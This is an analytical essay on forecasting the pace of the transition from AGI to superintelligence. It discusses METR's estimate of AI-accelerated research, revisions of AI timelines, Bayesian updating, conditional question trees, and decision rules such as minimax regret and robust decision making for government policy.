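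McCandlish's reason may be good, but it doesn't help readers judge the estimate. They have to consider how likely METR would have been to reach the same conclusion if the true speed-up were small. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which counts in its favor. But it acknowledged that its criticism of redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret that evidence.

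Readers also risk counting the same evidence several times. Within two weeks, several well-known forecasters and commentators had moved their dates earlier, largely because of this one report. Suppose the report has a likelihood ratio of 3, and two people announce that it changed their minds. A reader who treats the report and both announcements as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 3, multiplies the odds by 27 and goes from 20% to 87%, when the evidence supports only 43%.

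In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought Anthropic might by then have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had given the group's earliest forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, a 50% chance before 2029. Now every member thought one would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave the next step, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, a 35–65% chance before 2028. For superintelligence, they cited a toy model by Tom Davidson in which it arrives in about a year if better software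 alone can sustain accelerating progress.

The group translated METR's numbers into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. (Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.) They stressed that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, AI would have to multiply research labor by about 2.6 to speed up progress 1.7-fold with the same chips.

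Their August model had not expected this. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it gave less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. They therefore tried several other methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
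| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The last method applies the likelihood ratio by computer. Each simulation uses different assumptions, so discarding the simulations that don't match the new observation leaves the assumptions that fit it best. When the group also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the forecast moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

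This works only if the model is roughly right. A result that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model, and filtering the simulations doesn't account for that. Suppose someone had 80% confidence in the model and thought that, if it was wrong, a 1.7-fold acceleration had a 20% chance. If the chance under the model was 4%, seeing that acceleration should lower their confidence in the model to 44%. Lifland and colleagues did look for what had gone wrong, but reached no strong conclusions. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

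The input is also less exact than the filter makes it look. If METR's lower figure of 1.3 is right and AI accounts for 80% of that speedup, AI has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

### Revisions in both directions

The November forecast partly reversed an earlier change. After *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, in the sense of AI that matches top experts, had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. In 2026 the group's dates for automated coding, an earlier milestone, moved the other way:

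| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August dates assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, so they may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones.

The December forecast gave later dates mainly because the group had changed its model. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the next revision came more from new data. The group had thought that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut that estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced his estimate of the task length required for automated coding from three years to one. The median dates for AI that matches top experts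 moved about a year and a half earlier.

The group gave a little weight to the views of AI company employees who expected automated research soon. It reasoned that if nobody at these companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the expectations of those who do think so must be at least slight evidence in favor.

A forecast that later changes may still have been reasonable when it was made, since forecasters should respond to new evidence. But readers should be suspicious if they can predict the direction of the next revision. The group moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, including in November. If moves in either direction were equally likely, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the group had been reacting too slowly.

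Mowshowitz made a broader version of this complaint, arguing that anyone who made a large update in November had probably made a mistake earlier and should have expected roughly what METR found. In its documentation for another model six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid acceleration for some time. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now overreacting. Mowshowitz put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% but, barring a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

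The complaint fairly applies to people who had ignored the companies. But an outside estimate should count for more than a company's own, especially when the company is about to sell shares to the public. Suppose Anthropic would announce an AI-driven speed-up 90% of the time if it was real and 60% of the time if it wasn't. The announcement would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If METR would confirm a real speed-up 70% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, its confirmation would have a ratio of 3.5. Someone who had already fully accounted for the announcement could therefore still have had good reason to change their forecast in November.

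Forecasters can make late updates easier to spot by stating precisely, in advance, what evidence would change their minds. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he learned that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, with no AI and no loss of quality. He thought this was very unlikely to be true.

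### Benchmarks and real work

Naam mainly objects that forecasters rely on tests much tidier than real research. Google and OpenAI have both published how often their AI agents succeed at internal tasks. Naam calculates that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks that take about 16 minutes. OpenAI's figure already includes a generous adjustment for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates of task length based on benchmark scores are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The gap widened between June and October because performance on real tasks improved more slowly than the forecasts implied.

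Part of the gap was predictable, because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in that kind of work might be up to ten times as fast. A factor of three or four remains unexplained.

The same company's data look different at a lower success rate. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of tasks that agents complete by themselves rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability had at least roughly doubled in seven months. The researchers may have been choosing different tasks by then, which would make the comparison less exact.

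Both results can be right. Agents are improving quickly at hard tasks on which they often fail, while remaining unreliable on fairly short ones. Which matters more depends on how much trouble a failure causes. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if a researcher can spot a bad result in a minute, but it may be useless if checking takes a day. An AI workforce without human supervisors would have to be either highly reliable or good at catching its own mistakes, so Naam's figures are stronger evidence against a fully automated research loop in 2027 than against a twofold speed-up now.

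METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some AI capabilities were still improving exponentially but were getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in its original set. But tasks that take days are expensive to test on people, and the most important research tasks often have no answer that a computer can check.

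Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so the first result is good evidence that models couldn't yet do all of that research in late 2026. It is weaker evidence about how long it would take before they could.

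### Observations that would separate a fast transition from a slow one

A useful indicator should behave differently depending on how the transition will go. Four are especially promising.

| Indicator | Before or during a fast transition | Before or during a slow one |
|---|---|---|
| Research output from the same chips as AI labor grows | Keeps rising strongly | Rises at first, then levels off |
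| Long and open-ended tasks | AI gets better at choosing research directions as well as writing code | Gains stay mostly where a computer can check the answer |
| Experiments and chips | AI gets more out of each experiment | AI researchers spend more and more time waiting for results |
| Ability above the human level | Progress continues at a similar or faster pace | Progress slows once AI has no better human work to learn from |

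The first could separate the two cases most clearly. Suppose a company increases its AI research labor tenfold while its computing power for experiments stays the same. Under Tadepalli's formula, progress should be about 3.5 times as fast. If labor can't replace experiments at all, progress should hardly change. Whitfill and Wu couldn't tell these possibilities apart with their 27 observations, but AI labor is now growing so quickly that a few years or even months of internal data might be enough.

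Outside forecasters would need AI companies to publish relevant measurements. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The figures on AI's share of research and on computing power would help a forecaster a great deal, especially alongside a measure of research progress. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down, so a forecaster would also have to know whether progress slowed because of a bottleneck or because companies chose to slow it.

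OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and their answers are another clue to how well AI labor replaces chips. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If losing 40% of the staff would cancel out the benefit of the agents, the agents multiply the team's labor by about 1.7. On Tadepalli's formula, the answer about computing power implies a multiplier of only about 1.3. Both multipliers rest on guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they are far below the twelvefold gains in Anthropic's polls and below the 2.6-fold increase in labor that a 1.7-fold acceleration would require.

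For open-ended work, success rates by type of task are more informative than an average. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code to run finished models. An average could rise just because researchers gave agents more monitoring to do. Improvement on the tasks where agents do worst would be better evidence of a fast transition, since the tasks AI can't do may limit the speed of the whole process.

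Evidence about AI progress beyond the human level will probably come last. METR has looked at whether language models have sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. More discoveries could mean that AI is getting better, or only that companies are paying for more attempts, so it would help to know the cost of each discovery. The evidence would be stronger if AI had already passed the best people in a field and its next advances came at shorter intervals without a matching increase in computing power.

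All these indicators are less useful if the transition is fast. Researchers can measure each of them many times and correct their methods if the transition takes ten years, but an annual report might contain no measurements from a transition that takes eight months. Companies would have to report monthly for outsiders to notice a fast transition while it was under way.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method called conditional trees to help researchers choose which events to track. Interviewers ask experts which events in the near future would most change their minds about a distant outcome, then turn the answers into questions that will have clear results. Forecasters estimate how likely each result is, and how likely the distant outcome would be after each one. The best questions are those whose results are expected to change the forecast most.

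This example uses the forecaster who gives a 20% chance that the transition will take less than a year, and three questions about the next twelve months. The probabilities below are invented.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI master another difficult coding benchmark? | 90% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Will AI build a far better successor in a week without help? | 1% | 90% | 19% | 1.4 points |
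| Will a tenfold rise in AI labor at least triple research progress on the same chips? | 28% | 43% | 11% | 13 points |

The benchmark would probably get the most news coverage, but its result wouldn't change the forecast. A "yes" to the second question would resolve a lot of uncertainty, but the answer will almost certainly be "no", and we would learn very little from that. The third question is the most useful because both answers are reasonably likely and either would change the forecast.

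The questions form a tree when each answer determines the next question. If the answer to the third question is "yes", the forecaster could ask whether progress speeds up again the following year without a faster supply of chips. Suppose the chance of this is 70% if the transition will be fast and 20% if it will be slow. A second "yes" would raise the forecast from 43% to 72%. A "no" would suggest that the early acceleration was a one-time gain and lower the forecast to 22%, almost where it began.

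A tree also helps two people find out why they disagree. Naam and Kokotajlo might disagree about how likely AI is to pass 80% reliability on day-long research tasks next year, or about how much that would matter. If they agree that it would matter a great deal and disagree only about whether it will happen, a year of OpenAI's data could bring them much closer together.

The rankings are only as reliable as the conditional probabilities behind them. Forecasters may misjudge how an answer would change their forecasts, and nobody can check whether that answer justified a forecast of 43% or 30% until long afterwards, if ever. The method is better at showing which evidence people consider important than at showing that they are right.

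### From no number to a probability, and from a probability to a date

Researchers who withhold numbers, as Genewein and colleagues do, need a standard for when to start giving them. A reasonable standard is that forecasters can name several observations that would change their number, estimate roughly how likely each is before a fast and a slow transition, and defend those estimates. They don't need a precise starting probability. Suppose reasonable starting probabilities for a transition of less than a year run from 10% to 40%, and reasonable likelihood ratios for METR's report run from 1 to 3. The revised probability then lies between 10% and 67%. That range is very wide, but it rules out treating a fast transition as nearly impossible or nearly certain.

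A large group that has to agree on one statement could set a higher standard. It might wait until METR or someone else finds a similar acceleration at a second company, with enough public evidence for other teams to repeat the analysis. If those teams assigned similar likelihood ratios to the same data, the group would have good reason to publish a probability. If one team's ratio was 1 and another's was 10, it would be more honest to publish the range and the reason for it than to average them.

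A forecaster needs much stronger evidence to give a narrow range of dates. Raising the probability of a transition lasting less than a year from 20% to 80% requires a combined likelihood ratio of 16. Two independent observations with a ratio of 3 each would raise it to 69%, and a third would raise it to 87%. Independent observations are hard to find when most of the data come from a handful of companies that use similar chips and methods. The forecaster would also need a practical threshold for ASI, measurements of the feedback loop across several rounds of improvement, and a record of equally narrow ranges for nearer milestones that contained the actual dates about as often as their stated probabilities implied.

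Surprises are usually a reason to keep a range wide. METR's report gave the AI Futures Project good reason to move its dates earlier, but the group had just seen a result that had less than a 4% chance under its most aggressive model. Evidence that a model has failed can justify a new central date and also make very early and very late dates harder to rule out.

The forecast for 2027 can be tested as the year passes. Suppose someone gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly at 5% a month. If none has appeared by the end of June, the 30% assigned to those six months is ruled out, and the chance of one arriving in 2027 should fall from 60% to 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7), even without other news. If the companies have deliberately slowed down by then, the forecast's condition no longer holds, and the lack of a superhuman AI researcher would be much weaker evidence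 about how fast the technology could have gone.

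## Which decisions need a date, a probability or neither

A government might have to decide whether to buy a safety measure that costs 1 unit of money. The measure would avert a loss of 20 units if the transition from AGI to ASI takes less than a year, and would achieve nothing if it takes longer. The expected loss it averts is 20 multiplied by the chance of a fast transition, so it is worth buying if that chance is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If one forecaster puts the chance at 10% and another at 60%, the government doesn't need to know which is right, because it should buy the measure in either case.

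If the price rises to 6, the threshold becomes 6 ÷ 20, or 30%, and the forecasters disagree about whether the measure is worth it. The one at 10% expects to lose 2 without it, while the one at 60% expects to lose 12.

A forecast therefore needs only enough precision to place the chance on one side of the threshold. Someone who holds a range of 10–67% after METR's report knows enough to buy the cheap measure but not the expensive one. Narrowing the range to 35–67% would settle whether to buy the expensive one, and further work on the forecast would not change that decision.

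Mistakes close to the threshold also do little harm. If the true chance is 32% and the government skips the expensive measure because it estimates 28%, its expected loss is 6.4 instead of 6. If the true chance is 60% and it estimates 10%, its expected loss is 12 instead of 6.

Whether the expensive measure would work may matter more than how fast the transition is. If it has only an even chance of working, it averts an expected loss of 10 instead of 20, and the threshold doubles to 60%.

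### Choosing without a probability

Officials who trust neither forecast could instead compare regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available in hindsight. If they skip the expensive measure and the transition is fast, they lose 20 when they could have lost 6, so their regret is 14. If they buy it and the transition is slow, their regret is the 6 they spent unnecessarily.

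| | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the measure for 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Go without it | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The minimax-regret rule, from the statistician L. J. Savage, is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. Officials following it here would buy the measure, even if they thought the chance of a fast transition was 10% and expected to save 4 by going without.

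The rule lets people act together when they can't agree on probabilities. Savage offered it as a rule of thumb for groups whose probabilities are vague, provided everyone agrees that at least one option's largest possible loss is acceptably small. A government that can easily afford to waste 6 meets that condition, but one with a total budget of 6 may not.

However, the rule implicitly relies on a probability, because with two options and two outcomes it always gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance of each outcome. Officials who follow it will pay up to 10 for the measure, just as they would if they thought a fast transition had a 50% chance. They will pay 6 even if the chance is one in a million, and refuse to pay 11 even if the chance is 90%.

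Their choice can also depend on an option they would reject. Suppose a minister proposes closing the office that monitors AI companies, which would save 10 if the transition is slow and lose 40 if it is fast. The largest regret from closing the office is 34, so the officials reject the proposal. But closing the office would be the best choice in a slow transition, so the largest regret from buying the measure is now 16. The largest regret from going without the measure is still 14, so the officials should no longer buy it, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

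*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) reports other faults that Savage found. A view held by one person counts as much as one shared by a hundred, and participants can change the result by lying about how likely they think each future is.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues use regret differently in robust decision making, a method developed at RAND for deep uncertainty. They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. Analysts usually forecast first and then look for the plan that best suits the forecast. In robust decision making they start with a plan and look for futures that would break it:

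1. They list the possible actions, the uncertain factors outside anyone's control and the standards by which people will judge the results, then connect these in a simulation.
2. They run a plan through hundreds or even millions of simulated futures and measure its regret in each.
3. They search for the futures in which it does badly and find out what those futures have in common.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.
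5. Once they have a plan that fails in only a few futures, they calculate how likely those futures would have to be before a different plan became the better choice.

Probabilities mostly enter at the end, when only a few uncertainties still affect the decision.

In a demonstration about economic growth and pollution in the 21st century, Lempert and colleagues tested a plan that kept emissions per unit of economic output from rising after 2010, whatever the cost. It seemed to work well until a computer search found that it wrecked poorer countries' economies in a future where cutting pollution cost them about ten times as much as it had in the past. They then tried a plan that had the same target but relaxed it whenever the cost passed 1% of national income. This plan did badly in only 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. The best alternative in those 51 was to enforce looser targets at any cost.

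They calculated that the alternative would become the better choice only if each of the 51 futures were nearly ten times as likely as each of the remaining futures, which would give the 51 a total probability of roughly 18%. People only had to agree on whether that total was above or below about 18%, not on its exact value.

The same method can help with the expensive safety measure. Instead of buying it now or never, the government could spend 1 on preparations and pay the 6 only if there are signs that a fast transition is starting. The total costs and losses would be:

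| | Fast, with a timely warning | Fast, with no timely warning | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Go without | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Prepare and wait | 7 | 21 | 1 |

If four in five fast transitions give a timely warning, the forecaster at 10% expects preparing and waiting to cost 1.9, slightly less than the 2 for going without. The forecaster at 60% expects the same plan to cost 6.3, slightly more than the 6 for buying now. Both could accept it while still disagreeing about the transition.

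The plan fails when a fast transition comes without a timely warning. If only half of fast transitions gave one, the forecaster at 60% would expect the plan to cost 8.8 and would clearly prefer to buy now. So the government should estimate how much warning it could expect, which depends partly on whether AI companies report their progress every month or every year. Minimax regret would rank preparing and waiting last of the three options because its largest regret is 15. Yet when warnings are common, it is the best or nearly the best plan for both forecasters.

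### Whether the choice of futures already contains probabilities

As with the climate scenarios, people can end up treating each kind of future's share of a sample as its probability. If a plan fails in every fast transition and succeeds in all others, its success rate across 100 simulated transitions is 80% when 20 are fast, but only 40% when 60 are.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a general form of this objection, which is that a measure of robustness seems to stand in for the kind of probability that is supposed to be unavailable under deep uncertainty. They suggest the objection may have an answer.

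The choice of scenarios may affect the scores of plans more than their ranking. McPhail, Maier and colleagues tested this in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020), using a standard example, the Lake Problem. Different ways of choosing scenarios changed the plans' robustness scores a great deal but had a fairly small effect on their order. This is only one case study, and nobody knows whether the result would hold for a simulation of the transition to ASI.

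Lempert and colleagues saw a larger effect when they allowed for a sudden improvement in technology. The plan with the cost limit now did badly in 61 of 2,264 futures, and a different plan became the best alternative. To change the choice, each failing future had to be only five times as likely as each of the others, which gives the failing futures a total probability of about 12% instead of 18%.

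Lempert and colleagues reduce the problem by asking openly about the probability of failure in the final step. Stating the threshold as a total probability also helps, because it then doesn't depend on how many failing futures the computer drew. The threshold still depends on how bad those futures are on average, and they gave equal weight to every future within each group. They also advise analysts to keep doubtful futures in the sample at first, since leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one.

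### Unequal costs of error

People often argue that governments should prepare for early AGI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that prepared will have paid early for testing facilities and trained staff that are useful anyway.

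However, badly designed rules can protect large companies from start-ups, obstruct open-source developers and make it harder to use AI for defense. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and appear late. Sarma and colleagues add that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

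In the running example, the two sides disagree about the measure's cost of 6 and the loss of 20, not about the probability. If the loss is 20,000 instead, the measure is worth taking at any probability above 0.03%. If the measure also does 6 units of hidden damage to useful research, its real cost is 12 and the original threshold rises from 30% to 60%. Unequal costs of error can make a small probability important, but judging whether a measure is worthwhile still requires estimates of both costs and at least a rough idea of the probability.

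Sarma and colleagues recommend policies that do reasonably well in many futures. They separate investments that make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 from policies that depend on the date. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination belong to the first group. Strict safety requirements in the near term assume that AI will arrive soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes that it won't. They also want governments to respond to different evidence in different areas:

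| Policy area | When to act | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model shows a dangerous ability, before its release | The danger exists as soon as the model does |
| Research, training and computing | Continuously | Stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity visibly change | Governments can match the help to the disruption |

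For security, they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Governments can wait for evidence before helping workers, but they have to start on new benefit systems and retraining programs sooner, because these take years to legislate and set up.

This sorting is useful, but two of its categories depend on forecasts more than they seem to. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their preparations wouldn't be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right, so even an investment meant for all futures can fail in the fastest ones. Government support for AI research could itself shorten the transition, so someone who thinks a fast transition is likely and dangerous would want to know which research the money pays for before agreeing to fund it continuously.

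Their triggers for reassessment, such as AI doing more than half of AI research, are meant only to prompt a review, because people can't fully specify the right thresholds or responses in advance. A government can at least calculate how strong the evidence would have to be to change its decision. To move from 10% to the 30% threshold for the expensive measure, a forecaster needs evidence about 3.9 times as likely before a fast transition as before a slow one. Evidence only 3 times as likely would raise the forecast to 25%. The forecaster at 60% would need evidence 3.5 times as likely before a slow transition as before a fast one to stop supporting the measure.

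### Reform and resilience

Some measures are worth their cost whether the transition is fast or slow, so a government can justify them without a probability. If a measure costs 1 and averts a loss of 20 in a fast transition and 2 in a slow one, the government should adopt it however likely a fast transition is.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) mostly want measures of this kind. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They call for serious institutional reform and for making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense against AI risks. Their case does not depend on AI progress ending in superintelligence.

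Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI might find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to ask how drug testing could become faster without becoming unsafe, perhaps by doing more of it in simulations, whereas many people conclude only that AI's effects will be slow. Better drug testing would be valuable even if AI stopped improving.

They take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. They think AI is improving much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones.

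Their approach still depends on some forecasts. Institutional reform can take many years, so it helps with the transition only if there is enough time to carry it out. Slow adoption also gives less protection against deliberate misuse, because attackers needn't wait for organizations to adopt AI. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) accepts this and argues for resilience partly for that reason. It warns that governments that neglect resilience may have to impose more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

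Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument about regret in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They described what they saw as the median outcome and didn't try to quantify probabilities. They argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary, though transformative, technology. In the running example, that would mean the measure costs far more than 6. At a cost of 15, even minimax regret would favor going without it.

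Showing that reform and resilience deserve priority also takes more than showing that they are worthwhile. Suppose the government can afford only one measure costing 6. The original measure averts a loss of 20 if the transition is fast, while a reform program averts a loss of 9 whether or not it is fast. The reform is always worth its cost, but the original measure is the better choice if the chance of a fast transition is above 45% (9 ÷ 20). The forecasters would therefore disagree again, with the one at 10% choosing the reform and the one at 60% choosing the original measure.

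### When a government needs a range of dates

The best order for projects that take several years can depend on how likely ASI is to arrive in each year. A government might have only enough staff to work on one project at a time. A law requiring AI companies to report their progress takes one year and is worth 4 if it is in force when ASI arrives. A secure testing laboratory takes four years and is worth 10.

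| ASI arrives after | Value if the law comes first | Value if the laboratory comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0 | 0 |
| 1–4 years | 4 | 0 |
| 4–5 years | 4 | 10 |
| More than 5 years | 14 | 14 |

One forecaster gives a 30% chance of ASI in one to four years and 10% in four to five. The law should then come first, because that order gains 1.2 (0.3 × 4) in the earlier period and loses only 0.6 (0.1 × 6) in the later one. Another forecaster gives 15% and 25% for the same periods, so the laboratory should come first, because that order gains 1.5 (0.25 × 6) and loses 0.6 (0.15 × 4). Both forecasters give ASI a 40% chance of arriving in one to five years, so that probability alone isn't enough to choose the order. The choice doesn't depend on how the remaining 60% is split between arrival within a year and arrival after five years.

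A project manager also needs a single date to work toward, but it usually shouldn't be the median. If each year of finishing too late is nine times as bad as each year of finishing too early, the best target is the date with 10% of the probability before it (1 ÷ (1 + 9)). For safeguards that must be ready before AI automates coding, Lifland's August forecast would give a target of June 2027. A manager who had only the median, January 2030, would have aimed about two and a half years too late.

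### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published date for ASI might speed up AI development or prompt governments to slow it down. Sarma and colleagues point out that a late date can also reduce investment or make people complacent.

A forecast can be useful because it influences what people do. The Semiconductor Industry Association built its technology plans around Moore's law, which helped companies and governments coordinate years of investment. A shared forecast of the transition could help safety researchers and regulators in the same way. But AI companies and the people who forecast AI often belong to the same social networks, so a mistaken date could spread among them.

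In some cases no published probability can be correct. Suppose the chance of a fast transition is 60% if the government does nothing and 10% if it slows development, and the government slows development whenever the published forecast is above 30% and otherwise does nothing. If a forecaster publishes 60%, or any other number above 30%, the government acts and the chance falls to 10%. If the forecaster publishes 10%, or any other number up to 30%, the government does nothing and the chance is 60%.

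A race can create the opposite problem. If a forecast above 30% leads companies to invest enough to raise the chance from 10% to 60%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 10%, then either 10% or 60% would be correct if published. Two forecasters with the same evidence and an equal understanding of AI could give these two different forecasts, and whichever one the companies believed would be right.

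Forecasts conditional on policy avoid much of this trouble. In the first case, the forecaster can publish "60% without a slowdown and 10% with one", and both numbers remain correct whatever the government does. They also show how much difference a policy would make, which a single probability doesn't. Here a slowdown would cut the chance of losing 20 by 50 percentage points. That would avert an expected loss of 10, so the slowdown would be worth its cost of 6.

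That calculation works only if the slowdown causes the difference. Governments are more likely to slow AI down when it already seems to be accelerating, so an ordinary conditional forecast could make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is accelerating:

| | Chance of a slowdown | Chance of a fast transition without one | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research is accelerating | 80% | 60% | 40% |
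| Research is not accelerating | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The slowdown reduces the chance of a fast transition in each row. But when the rows are combined, the chance is about 36% given a slowdown and 19% without one, because most slowdowns happen when research is already accelerating. An official who compared only those two figures would reject a policy that works. Forecasters need to be asked what would happen if the government imposed a slowdown in current circumstances, rather than what they would expect on hearing that one had occurred.

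A conditional forecast also doesn't show whether its condition will hold. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and *AI 2040* recommends delaying ASI until 2040. A government can decide which of these courses to support, but a hospital planning its staffing can't, so the hospital also needs a probability that governments will slow AI development. Publishing the conditional forecast can change that probability, because some readers will respond by trying to stop the development and others by trying to finish it first.
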